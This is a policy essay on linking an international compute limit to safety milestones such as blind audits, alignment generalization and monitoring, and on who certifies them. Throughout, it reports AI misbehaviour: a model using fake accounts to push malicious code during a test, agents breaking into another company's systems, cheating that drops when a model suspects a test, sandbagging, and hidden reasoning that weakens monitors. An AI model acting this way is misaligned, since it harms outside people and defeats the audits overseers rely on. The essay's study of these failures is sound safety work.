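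The original aim may still be possible. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, since models are getting harder to monitor from the outside and there are more incidents to investigate. Nanda is harsher, and says that in one influential case all the work towards near-complete understanding was useless, while a very crude method succeeded. A treaty whose milestone was a complete account of a model would depend on work that fewer people are now doing.

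A model could also pass with features missing from the list, because researchers can list only the features that appear on the inputs they try. A feature that becomes active only when the model has a real chance to escape human control might never be listed.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team secretly trains a flaw into a model and another team has to find it. This tests whether auditors can discover a dangerous disposition without knowing in advance what it is. Because the first team knows what the flaw is, it can measure the auditors' error rate directly, which makes blind audits the most promising candidate for a treaty milestone.

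The clearest number so far is the 58% success rate of the best tools in AuditBench. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published an auditing game with the same format. It evaluated ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

Taylor, who works at the institute but was giving a personal view, is more optimistic than the 58% would suggest. Taylor thinks auditors can usually find a hidden goal that somebody has given a model, if the model is aware of having it. They can examine the model's internal activity, or write the first few words of an answer and let the model complete it. But Taylor suspects that auditors are "playing on easy-mode today", because future models will be better at subverting their overseers and will do work that is harder for people to check.

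The condition that the model is aware of its goal matters because flaws that researchers plant may well be easier for a model to describe than flaws that arise by accident during training. A method could find every planted flaw and still miss the accidental ones, which are the ones governments are worried about.

### Resistance to misuse

The claim here is that people who want dangerous help from a model can't get it, even if they try hard for a long time. The best-documented test is the closed trial whose winning defence failed within days in public. Finke adds that testers got harmful output in many individual cases even in the closed trial, and that a public model faces more than the trial's 3,000 hours of attacks. If 100 people each spent an hour a day attacking a public model, they would reach 3,000 hours in a month.

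Passing a test of resistance to malicious users would not show what a model does on its own initiative, as a 2026 test by UK AISI illustrates. The institute switched off the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, left its internet access on, and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one run in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Nobody was trying to misuse the model, so resistance to malicious users would not have been relevant.

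### Alignment training that carries over to new situations

Developers want a model trained to behave well in some situations to also behave well in very different ones. They can test this by training it on one set of cases and measuring its behaviour on others.

*Teaching Claude Why* found that older Claude models behaved better themselves after learning to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

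In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known alignment failures one at a time, including deception and sycophancy. An agent would search the literature, propose a training method, train a model for about half an hour on a single chip and check whether its scores on safety benchmarks improved. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations and on larger models. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

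So known failures that have a good benchmark may soon be easy to fix. However, Chen and colleagues chose the failures they studied because benchmarks already existed, and a treaty would also have to address failures that nobody has characterised. Anthropic draws a similar distinction in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), where it says that researchers can measure common failures but that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

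Lindsey, writing seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. UK AISI interviewed 25 outside experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, and they disagreed about whether training a model to be honest or to reason openly would still work outside the training environment. Alignment training has had real successes, but researchers can't yet predict which training will carry over to new contexts.

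Even if a method passed, it would have been tested only in "new" situations that the testers had thought of, and the model might have recognised them as tests.

### Why evaluation awareness undermines behavioural tests

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be 0% misaligned in Anthropic's misalignment tests, but it had become much better than its predecessors at detecting tests. As a crude remedy, Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's internal activity on two prompts, one saying that it was in a test and one saying that it was talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop detecting that it was in a test, and the researchers could start measuring again.

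Newer models notice tests even more often. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure is lower because its measure is narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the company found that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%.

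A model's test results are still informative even if it notices every test, provided it behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema calls this consistency evaluation invariance, and complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how much Mythos 5.2's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested, or in which direction.

A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards) a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line added to the start of the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). If a treaty had set the pass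 mark at 10% cheating, Fable 5.2 would have failed without the added line and passed with it. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

It is also hard to tell why a model behaved well. Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in the fake-accounts scenario, but XenoSpectrum reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. A treaty's certifier would have to settle disputes like this, probably with less access than those two organisations had.

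Certifiers could try to rely on monitoring instead, by reading what a model writes as it reasons and watching what it does. UK AISI's May report found that this largely works for today's systems. But by December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. Lindsey gives the example of Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

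### METR's review of the evidence for one company's models

Companies already try to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its conclusion on misalignment with eight claims. One is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely". Four arguments support that claim, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of them. Two of the arguments support only a conclusion of "somewhat unlikely", and the other two support "unlikely".

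Several moderately good arguments can add up to a strong one only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Evaluation awareness could weaken both the tests of current models and the experience with earlier ones, since much of that experience also came from tests. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness as a limitation, along with the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

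METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

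If existing models have been harmless because they are weak, their record is close to the worst reason for a government to raise a compute limit, because a higher limit would allow developers to build stronger models.

The review was fairly lightweight. METR based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. A deeper review might find stronger evidence or more problems.

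### A sample milestone

Blind audits are the easiest candidate to turn into treaty language, because they produce an error rate. Suppose that the limit is 10^24 FLOP. A first draft could look like this:

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | A published audit method misses at most 2% of dangerous hidden dispositions, even in models that recognise the audit. |
| Class of models | General-purpose language models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, from at least three developers, that score above a minimum level on capability tests. |
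| Test | An independent team prepares 300 models. It trains a hidden flaw into 150 of them and gives the other 150 a similar amount of harmless training. The auditors have full access to every model but don't know which ones have flaws. They must say which do and describe each flaw. |
| Pass mark | The auditors miss none of the 150 flawed models and wrongly accuse at most 15 of the others. |
| Replication | A second pair of teams from another country gets the same result with 300 new models. Everyone registers attempts in advance and publishes the failures. |
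| Expiry | The pass lapses after two years. It lapses sooner if the limit rises, if developers adopt a substantially different kind of model, or if somebody finds a serious flaw that the method missed. |

The harmless training prevents auditors from passing just by detecting that a model has been altered. The cap on wrong accusations rules out a method that calls every model flawed. To pass, a method must find all 150 flaws. A method with a true miss rate of 2% has only about a 5% chance of doing so (0.98^150 ≈ 0.05), so a worse method is unlikely to pass by luck.

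The AuditBench tools would have no realistic chance of passing. The milestone is therefore well beyond current science, though people can measure the gap.

One of the draft's many problems is that its zero-miss rule would often reject good methods. A method that misses only one flaw in 200 would fail more than half the time, and would pass both the original test and the replication only 22% of the time. Using 600 flawed models and allowing up to six misses would be better. A method that misses 2% of flaws would be about as likely to pass as under the draft's rule, but one that misses one in 200 would pass each test 97% of the time. This would require four times as many models, each of which needs an audit.

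The arithmetic also assumes that the 150 flaws are independent. If the team that plants them uses only ten basic tricks, 150 models provide little more information than ten. A method that fails completely on a quarter of all possible tricks would have about a 6% chance of working on ten chosen at random. So the draft should require a minimum number of distinct flaws, and someone would have to judge which flaws count as distinct.

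A more serious weakness is that the independent team would add artificial flaws to a finished model, whereas real misalignment can appear at any stage of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, because the problem arose much earlier. A better draft would include models whose original training had gone wrong in known ways. These would be much more expensive to make, since each would need its own training run.

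Meeting this milestone would show that the field can detect misalignment, but not that anyone can build an aligned model. If an audit found that a new model was deceptive, the developer could train the model until it passed, which might remove the deception or might only teach the model to hide it from that audit. A treaty would probably need a second milestone, perhaps based on alignment training that generalizes.

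Companies may also refuse to share the information needed for replication. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from accelerating other AI developers. That concern is sensible, and would be more so under a compute limit, because better training methods weaken the limit. But a second team can't replicate a result if it can't see how the first team got it. The replication clause would have to specify who may see confidential material, and a company that refused to show it could not count as one of the three developers.

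### Whether results below the limit apply above it

The sample milestone tests models trained with up to 10^24 FLOP, but governments would use it to decide about larger ones. Some evidence suggests that safety results carry over to larger models. The best fixes in the study by Chen and colleagues worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the one the agents had practised on. If a developer increases weights and data in proportion, a model 4.7 times larger takes about 22 times the compute (4.7^2 ≈ 22). A tenfold increase in the limit falls well within that range.

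This is encouraging but limited. The fixes were for known failures that a public benchmark could measure, and half an hour of training on one chip is enough only for quite small models. The worrying case is a larger model that can do something the smaller ones couldn't, such as recognise every audit. Fable 5.1 hardly responded to the line about a benchmark, but its successor cut its cheating by four-fifths. Studying only Fable 5.1 would have suggested that telling the model about the test made little difference. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

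Models above the limit already exist, so negotiators can test whether an auditing method works on them instead of guessing. The MIRI draft would leave these models running and allow supervised exceptions for safety testing. Auditors could develop their method on models below 10^24 FLOP, freeze it, and then try it on existing models trained with 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. Planting flaws for the auditors to find would normally take far less than the 10^23 FLOP that the draft allows for post-training. If the method found 98% of flaws at 10^24 and 97% at each larger size, governments would have good reason to trust it for a small increase in the limit, but a fall from 98% to 90% and then 60% would be good reason not to. The sample milestone should require this test, though it would depend on the owners of the largest models handing them over.

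This check works only while existing models are more capable than the new ones a higher limit would allow. If the limit rose to 10^25 FLOP and training methods kept improving threefold a year, new models would match today's 10^27 FLOP models in about 4.2 years. If methods improved tenfold a year, it would take two years. After that, auditors couldn't try their method on a model stronger than the new ones until governments allowed developers to build one.

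## Who sets the milestones and who certifies them

Tying a compute limit to milestones involves three powers: writing a milestone such as the blind audit, judging whether the auditors have passed, and deciding whether to raise the limit. Published plans often give two or all three of them to the same body. This saves time, and the people who understand a test well enough to write it are often the best judges of the results. But it also makes it much easier to raise the limit without evidence that the milestone has been met.

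One draft milestone requires auditors to find all 150 planted flaws. If they missed three, a body that sets the milestones, certifies the results and controls the compute limit could lower the pass mark to 147, declare success and raise the limit in a single meeting. Its members might have good reasons, since a zero-miss rule rejects many good methods. They might also be giving in to pressure, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

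If the powers were separate, the certifier would have to report that the auditors had failed. Only the people who wrote the pass mark could change it, and they could insist on a new test under the new mark. Governments could still raise the limit, but they would have to explain why they were overriding a published finding. Separation would cause delays, especially when a milestone turned out to be badly written, and opponents of a higher limit could obstruct three bodies instead of one.

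### How the plans divide the powers

Miotti's agency would come close to holding all three, and it would be judging its own research.

The MIRI agreement, by Scher and colleagues, splits power over the rules between a technical body and an Executive Council. The head of the technical body, the Director-General, proposes changes to the thresholds, while the council sets policy and appoints the Director-General. The council's initial members, the United States and China, must both agree before it does anything new, but either alone can veto a decision by the technical body.

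If negotiators added milestones to this agreement, the technical body would be the obvious certifier. Its independence would depend heavily on the Director-General, whose four-year term the council can renew once. Anyone who wanted a second term would have to stay on good terms with both governments, which could be awkward just before an important finding. A single longer term would be safer. Either country could also block the technical body's budget, but neither could easily dismiss a Director-General over an unwelcome result, because a recall would presumably need the other's consent.

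The Director-General's emergency power to change the thresholds for thirty days also has a gap, because the text does not restrict it to lowering them. Models trained during a temporary increase would still exist after it ended, and the largest data centre that Epoch AI lists could perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in thirty days. Either government could veto an increase, and raising the thresholds would rarely be the right response to a security emergency, but negotiators could easily close the gap.

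Countries outside the council would have little influence. The council could invite some to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they could not vote unless the council admitted them as members.

The five-year agreement that Finke proposes gives the signatories more control, because the conditions that the new organisation drafts would need their approval. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, so a breakthrough in alignment would not be enough to meet them. Finke expects some governments to worry about AI much more than others, and wants the signatories to have this control so that the organisation can't impose conditions that are too lax or too strict.

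The organisation that drafts the conditions would also judge whether they had been met. Nobody would check that judgment, although the signatories would check the drafting. Finke describes the limit as rising once the condition holds, without mentioning another vote, so the organisation's finding would in effect decide whether the limit rises. A second organisation could make that judgment instead, or the signatories could have sixty days to block an increase.

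Getting every signatory to accept the conditions may be the hardest part. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, which makes 33 states. If each independently had a 95% chance of accepting a given draft, the chance that all 33 would accept it is about 18%. If they were still deadlocked after five years and did not extend the agreement, it would end. The limit could therefore lapse because the country most worried about AI refused, out of caution, to accept the conditions.

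Finke's alternative is to let a designated subset of the signatories approve the conditions. Choosing the United States and China, the obvious subset, would bring back the voting rule in the MIRI agreement.

Any signatory could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, and signatories would need time to respond if an outsider started catching up. But the clause also gives countries that want a higher limit more bargaining power, because they can threaten to leave, while those that want to keep the limit gain nothing by leaving.

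### What to ask an expert council

Under either plan, governments could appoint a council of experts. Its power would depend on what they asked it.

Governments could ask experts for an overall estimate of the risk, as in Finke's question about human extinction. To produce it, the experts would have to choose which dangers to count, weigh the evidence on each and guess how governments and companies would behave. If the treaty tied the limit to this estimate, the experts would in practice hold all three powers. A government that disliked the estimate could not easily tell which step it disagreed with.

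The alternative is to ask whether researchers have solved particular problems that the signatories consider central to safe AI. Finke compares this with the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of seven problems in mathematics. Governments would choose the problems and decide how much risk to accept, and experts would only certify solutions. Experts who disagree completely about the risk of extinction could still agree on whether an audit found 98% of the planted flaws.

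Researchers might solve every problem on the list and still miss the most important one, so the council should be able to propose additions, but only at fixed intervals and with the governments' approval. Without these restrictions, its more cautious members could keep the limit in place forever by adding a problem whenever somebody solved one.

Plan A, in *AI 2040*, relies less on an international certifier. Each state regulates its own companies, and open research lets other countries check the work. This would suit governments that don't want foreign officials judging their companies. But each government would be judging companies that its economy, and perhaps its military, depended on. Open publication also makes it easier to check methods than particular results. Chinese researchers could try a published American auditing method on their own models, but they would need access to an American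 model to confirm that it had passed.

Plan A puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on Plan A, write in *How to pace the US frontier* that in reality it may be good to start with domestic rules and then expand them. If the US did that, an American regulator would probably write the first milestones, and other countries would have to decide whether to adopt wording designed for American companies.

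### How the voting rule shifts the risk

A voting rule that makes it harder to raise the limit too early usually makes it more likely that the limit will never rise. The table illustrates this with nine countries, including the United States and China, voting on whether a new alignment method justifies a higher limit. If the method is sound, each country has a 90% chance of voting yes. If it is unsound, each has a 20% chance of voting yes by mistake. The last column instead assumes that each country has a 5% chance of opposing every increase, whatever the evidence. All the figures assume that the countries decide independently.

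| Rule | Chance of raising the limit for an unsound method | Chance of raising it for a sound method | Chance that permanent opponents block every increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (5 of 9) | 2% | Over 99% | Under 0.1% |
| Two-thirds (6 of 9) | 0.3% | 99% | Under 0.1% |
| The United States and China both agree; nobody else votes | 4% | 81% | 10% |
| Two-thirds, including the United States and China | 0.1% | 81% | 10% |
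| Unanimity (9 of 9) | Under 0.001% | 39% | 37% |

Unanimity almost rules out a mistaken increase, but it rejects a sound method more often than not and leaves more than a one in three chance that the limit can never rise. The two-thirds rule does well in every column. The US-Chinese double veto does worse in all of them, because two independent opinions contain less information than nine.

The argument for the double veto is political. Neither the United States nor China is likely to join an agreement in which smaller countries could outvote it on something this important, and the agreement would be nearly useless unless both joined. If negotiators have to accept the double veto, they should consider requiring a two-thirds vote as well. In the example, adding that requirement makes a mistaken increase about thirty times less likely and has almost no effect on the other two risks.

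Repeated votes are also dangerous. If supporters could resubmit the same unsound method every year, and each vote were independent, the double veto's 4% risk would grow to about one in three over ten years. A treaty could prevent this by requiring new evidence before another vote.

The results in the table depend heavily on the assumption of independence, but real governments would read the same certifier's report and hear from the same companies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the report is wrong in a way that convinces everybody. The chance of raising the limit for an unsound method is then at least 10% under every rule in the table, including unanimity. The quality of the report could easily matter more than the voting rule.

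### Finding an independent certifier

Most people who can judge the evidence work for the companies the limit would hold back, or for organisations those companies fund. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so a certifier could not simply recruit from outside the industry.

Experts' conflicts of interest are a worse problem when the milestones apply to the whole field. When a regulator reviews one company's licence application, an expert from a rival company has no reason to be generous. But if certifying a milestone would raise the compute limit for every company, they all want it certified, so appointing experts from several companies does not balance their interests.

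People outside the companies have conflicts of interest too. Academics may depend on grants from a company, or on access to models that the company could withdraw. Some nonprofits raise money by warning that nobody has solved alignment. A researcher who has argued for years that a method can't work may be slow to recognise that it does.

Companies also help write the rules. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Negotiators should still consult companies about milestones, because companies know which tests are practical, but they shouldn't let a company choose the pass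 mark.

The American government currently leaves a lot to the AI companies. In September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

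According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. External auditors are better than none, but an auditor who hopes to keep a client has a reason not to upset it. A certifier for the whole field should not depend on any company's goodwill.

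A treaty could reduce these conflicts of interest, though it couldn't remove them. Company researchers could give evidence but not vote. Certifiers could sell their shares in AI companies and agree not to join one for several years after they stop certifying. Every developer could pay a fixed levy towards the certifier's budget, so that none could choose the certifier or threaten to stop paying it.

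The United States and China could also each run a certification team, just as they would verify compliance in parallel under the MIRI agreement. Governments would raise the limit only if both teams reported a pass. If each team wrongly approved an unsound method 10% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve it only 1% of the time. To keep their mistakes as independent as possible, the teams should use different staff and prepare their own test models.

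### What access a certifier would need

To run a blind audit, a certifier would need to be able to use the models freely, examine their internal activity and train altered copies. It would also need the training code and data, versions of each model saved during training, incident records and the results of failed attempts. It would need the right to publish its findings without the company's permission. METR did not have that right when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

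The MIRI draft already gives the technical body much of this access, including code, data and copies of models, but the purpose is to supervise individual training runs. A certifier would also need access to the larger models trained before the treaty, to check whether an auditing method works above the limit.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for its competitors. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators.

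These evaluators could give a certifier some of the evidence that is hardest to get from outside the company. They might notice a problem that appears halfway through training but is no longer visible in the final model, or learn about an incident before the company has decided how to describe it.

But they could not replace one. A team inside Anthropic mostly learns about Anthropic, whereas a field-wide milestone needs evidence from several developers. The role Amodei describes also doesn't include deciding how much compute anyone may use. As long as participation is voluntary, a company can stop cooperating. Amodei cites the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have a regulator's legal powers behind them.

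Amodei also rejects a halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the second essay. The essay's outline for legislation includes embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improving AI. A compute treaty could still use the evaluators if it required every large developer to admit them, paid them from common funds and let them share confidential findings with the certifier.

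### What exists in late 2026

The official bodies closest to a certifier are the national institutes that test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute has published some of the most useful evidence on evaluation awareness and monitoring, but it doesn't control a compute limit. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft bill that would establish CAISI in law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. This would make CAISI more permanent, but its director would still be chosen by the head of a department that promotes American business.

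CAISI might also be too small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to assess models would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new industry of private assessors. A certifier would make fewer decisions, but each would take a lot of work, since the blind audit alone needs hundreds of specially trained models.

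The United States and China have much less in common to build on. They agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, and Amodei credits the White House with steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents. One government could use a hotline to warn the other about an AI system that had escaped its developer's control, but neither could use it to examine the other's models. The dialogue might be a good place for experts to compare auditing methods, which would reveal fewer secrets than comparing models.

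In Congress, there are three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and how much the government can require:

| Bill | Who tests models | Main power over developers |
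|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards, and bounds on capability growth or on the inputs to development |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before each advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

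Private verifiers raise the same worries about independence as the auditors under the White House accord.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills would authorize anyone to declare that the field had met a safety milestone. MONITOR is a licensing scheme, and most of the powers in the other two bills also apply to one company or model at a time.

SAFE comes closest to a field-wide limit. It would let CAISI require companies to stay within bounds on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which presumably include compute. CAISI might be able to set the same bound for every company and loosen it when safety methods improved. But Hashim and colleagues do not mention requiring CAISI to make a finding about the science first. CAISI could then set the bound, judge the evidence and change the bound, so one agency would again have all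 three powers.

The bill's sponsors want it to adapt as the technology changes. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would also include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

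Another proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems across the field can research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Tracking these capabilities would help a government decide when to tighten a limit, but it would not show that anyone had learned how to make a larger model safe.

Congress could add a field-wide finding to SAFE without creating another agency. For example, it could write the first milestone into the law, have an independent panel report each year on whether researchers had met it, and forbid CAISI to loosen a compute limit until the panel reported that they had. The finding would have no legal force in China, but Chinese researchers could try to reproduce it. Treaty negotiators would also learn which parts of the milestone's wording caused trouble before they had to agree on wording of their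 own.

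## Raising the limit in steps

Governments could raise the limit a little at a time, with a separate requirement for each increase. If a panel lifted the limit entirely after one finding, it would have to be right about models far more capable than any it had seen. Smaller increases would make each decision less risky, and what researchers learned from models at one level would help them judge the next.

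For example, the limit might rise from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP after two teams pass the blind audit. The next increase might require the same audit to work on models trained near the new limit, along with evidence that alignment training carries over to new situations. Negotiators could wait to set later requirements until people know more.

The rule for lowering the limit would have to keep applying between increases, or each step would be larger than it looks. Without the rule, if the limit rises tenfold every two years and methods improve threefold a year, the effective compute of the largest legal run grows 90-fold over those two years. If methods improve tenfold a year, it grows 1,000-fold, and leaving the limit unchanged for a year has the same effect as raising it tenfold.

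Plan A, from *AI 2040*, defines its main stages by AI capabilities rather than FLOP. The stages therefore don't need adjusting as methods improve, but nobody can be sure which stage a new model belongs to until it exists.

### Plan A

Plan A is a recommendation by the AI Futures Project, told as a story, which the project does not expect the world to follow. In the story, a deal delays superintelligence until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030, according to the project's announcement.

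The United States and China make the deal in 2029. They declare their computing hardware and stop training new models for about a year while they work out the rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the plan's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, since most are in data centres too big to hide and sales records would lead to many of the others.

Training then resumes, and AI gradually improves, reaching the level of top human experts about five years after the deal begins. Companies have to publish how they train their models, so other countries can object to a method before it spreads. Publication also lets slower companies catch up, which is meant to reduce the risk that a few people use a large lead in AI to seize power.

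In the mid-2030s, the countries pause again. They allow superintelligence only once they have very high confidence in alignment, which takes another five years in the story. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explained in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

Kokotajlo also expects several unplanned halts, during which developers might have to reassess and repeat some training runs with a different design. He thinks all of this would take far more than a few months. His main worry is hidden failures, where a capable model realises that it is misaligned and conceals this until it no longer needs to.

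Even with this slowdown, change would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards. The economy would be growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and countries would agree to cap growth at one doubling a year using tradable compute permits. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans would have jobs, and the rest would live on a dividend from the AI economy.

The authors estimate a 5–20% chance that governments adopt something like Plan A. Even if governments did, Kokotajlo would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

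Plan A has a field-wide scientific condition only for its last stage. Before that, regulators in each country judge particular models and training methods. The condition is no more precise than Miotti's "compelling evidence", but governments could study increasingly capable models for about five years before they had to settle its terms.

### Plan S and the risk that the deal fails

Under Plan S, AI would stop becoming more capable much earlier than under Plan A. Of its several versions, which include a permanent halt, *AI 2040* favours a halt of at least three to five years. AI would then advance to expert level and later to superintelligence, much more slowly than under Plan A. Of the plans in *AI 2040*, this is the closest to a compute limit with milestones.

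The authors prefer Plan A mainly because they don't expect an international deal to last. One of them estimates a roughly 35–40% chance that the deal will decline within five years, divided about equally between dissolving and losing much of its force. If the annual risk were constant, the chance of decline would be about 25% within three years and 60% within ten.

If the deal dissolved after three years of Plan A, people would have had three years of increasingly capable AI to help with alignment research and to study for warning signs. Three years of Plan S would have given them the same amount of time but much less work from AI. The same author also guesses, without much confidence, that better AI would help countries develop technologies that make the deal more stable.

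The case for Plan S is that its first phase is simpler. Under Plan A, governments have to keep deciding what pace of AI development is safe, and one bad judgment could cause the catastrophe they are trying to avoid. The same author thinks that if the deal were very unlikely to fail, the two plans would be close in merit, and Plan S might be better.

However, a high risk of failure also counts against Plan A. If the deal broke down in its third year, countries would restart the race with better models than they would have under Plan S. Kokotajlo says the world could also have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when the deal began, so the race would go faster than the one the deal had prevented.

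Plan A proposes that data centres built after the deal should not outlast it. The United States and China would each build theirs in countries that the other could easily reach. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own hardware before the other could seize it.

Destroying chips would undo some of the progress, but not the improvements in training methods, which every company would already have read about. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the extra compute "dry tinder". One of the authors has since suggested a version of Plan A that addresses this concern by relying mainly on compute limits to hold AI back, and says it would also be easier to enforce. That version would be much closer to the MIRI draft.

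### Who decides on each step

A plan with many steps needs a way to settle many disputes. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic argues that Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring and destroying compute but almost none for deciding what countries may do with it.

The critic takes an example from the story itself, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because their safety cases depend on studying a model before release, and a model that keeps learning could pick up dangerous abilities afterwards. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten each other on the phone until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

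The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. Under Plan A, the last resort is for each country to wreck a growing part of the other's economy, and a government would want to know what steps would come before that.

A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better proposal. The co-author argued that even without one, open research and the threat of destroying compute would be a big improvement on the current situation.

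That may be true, but the critic answered that governments might refuse to sign such an open-ended agreement. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, but no similar tool can detect a dangerous AI project, and experts would probably disagree about whether one existed. Either government might also fear that its rival would destroy the compute for some unrelated advantage.

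A compute limit would leave less to argue about, because the text would already specify the FLOP limit and the pass mark for the next increase. The Chinese company's discovery would still be a problem, because a model that kept learning could change after passing an audit. The sample milestone covers this by cancelling a pass when developers adopt a substantially different kind of model. Somebody would have to decide what "substantially different" means, but that is a much narrower dispute.

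The same critic doubts that China would feel a need for the deal, since it trails the United States in AI by only about eight months and leads in many other industries. The author concedes that the argument for China joining would weaken if China caught up, but points out that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

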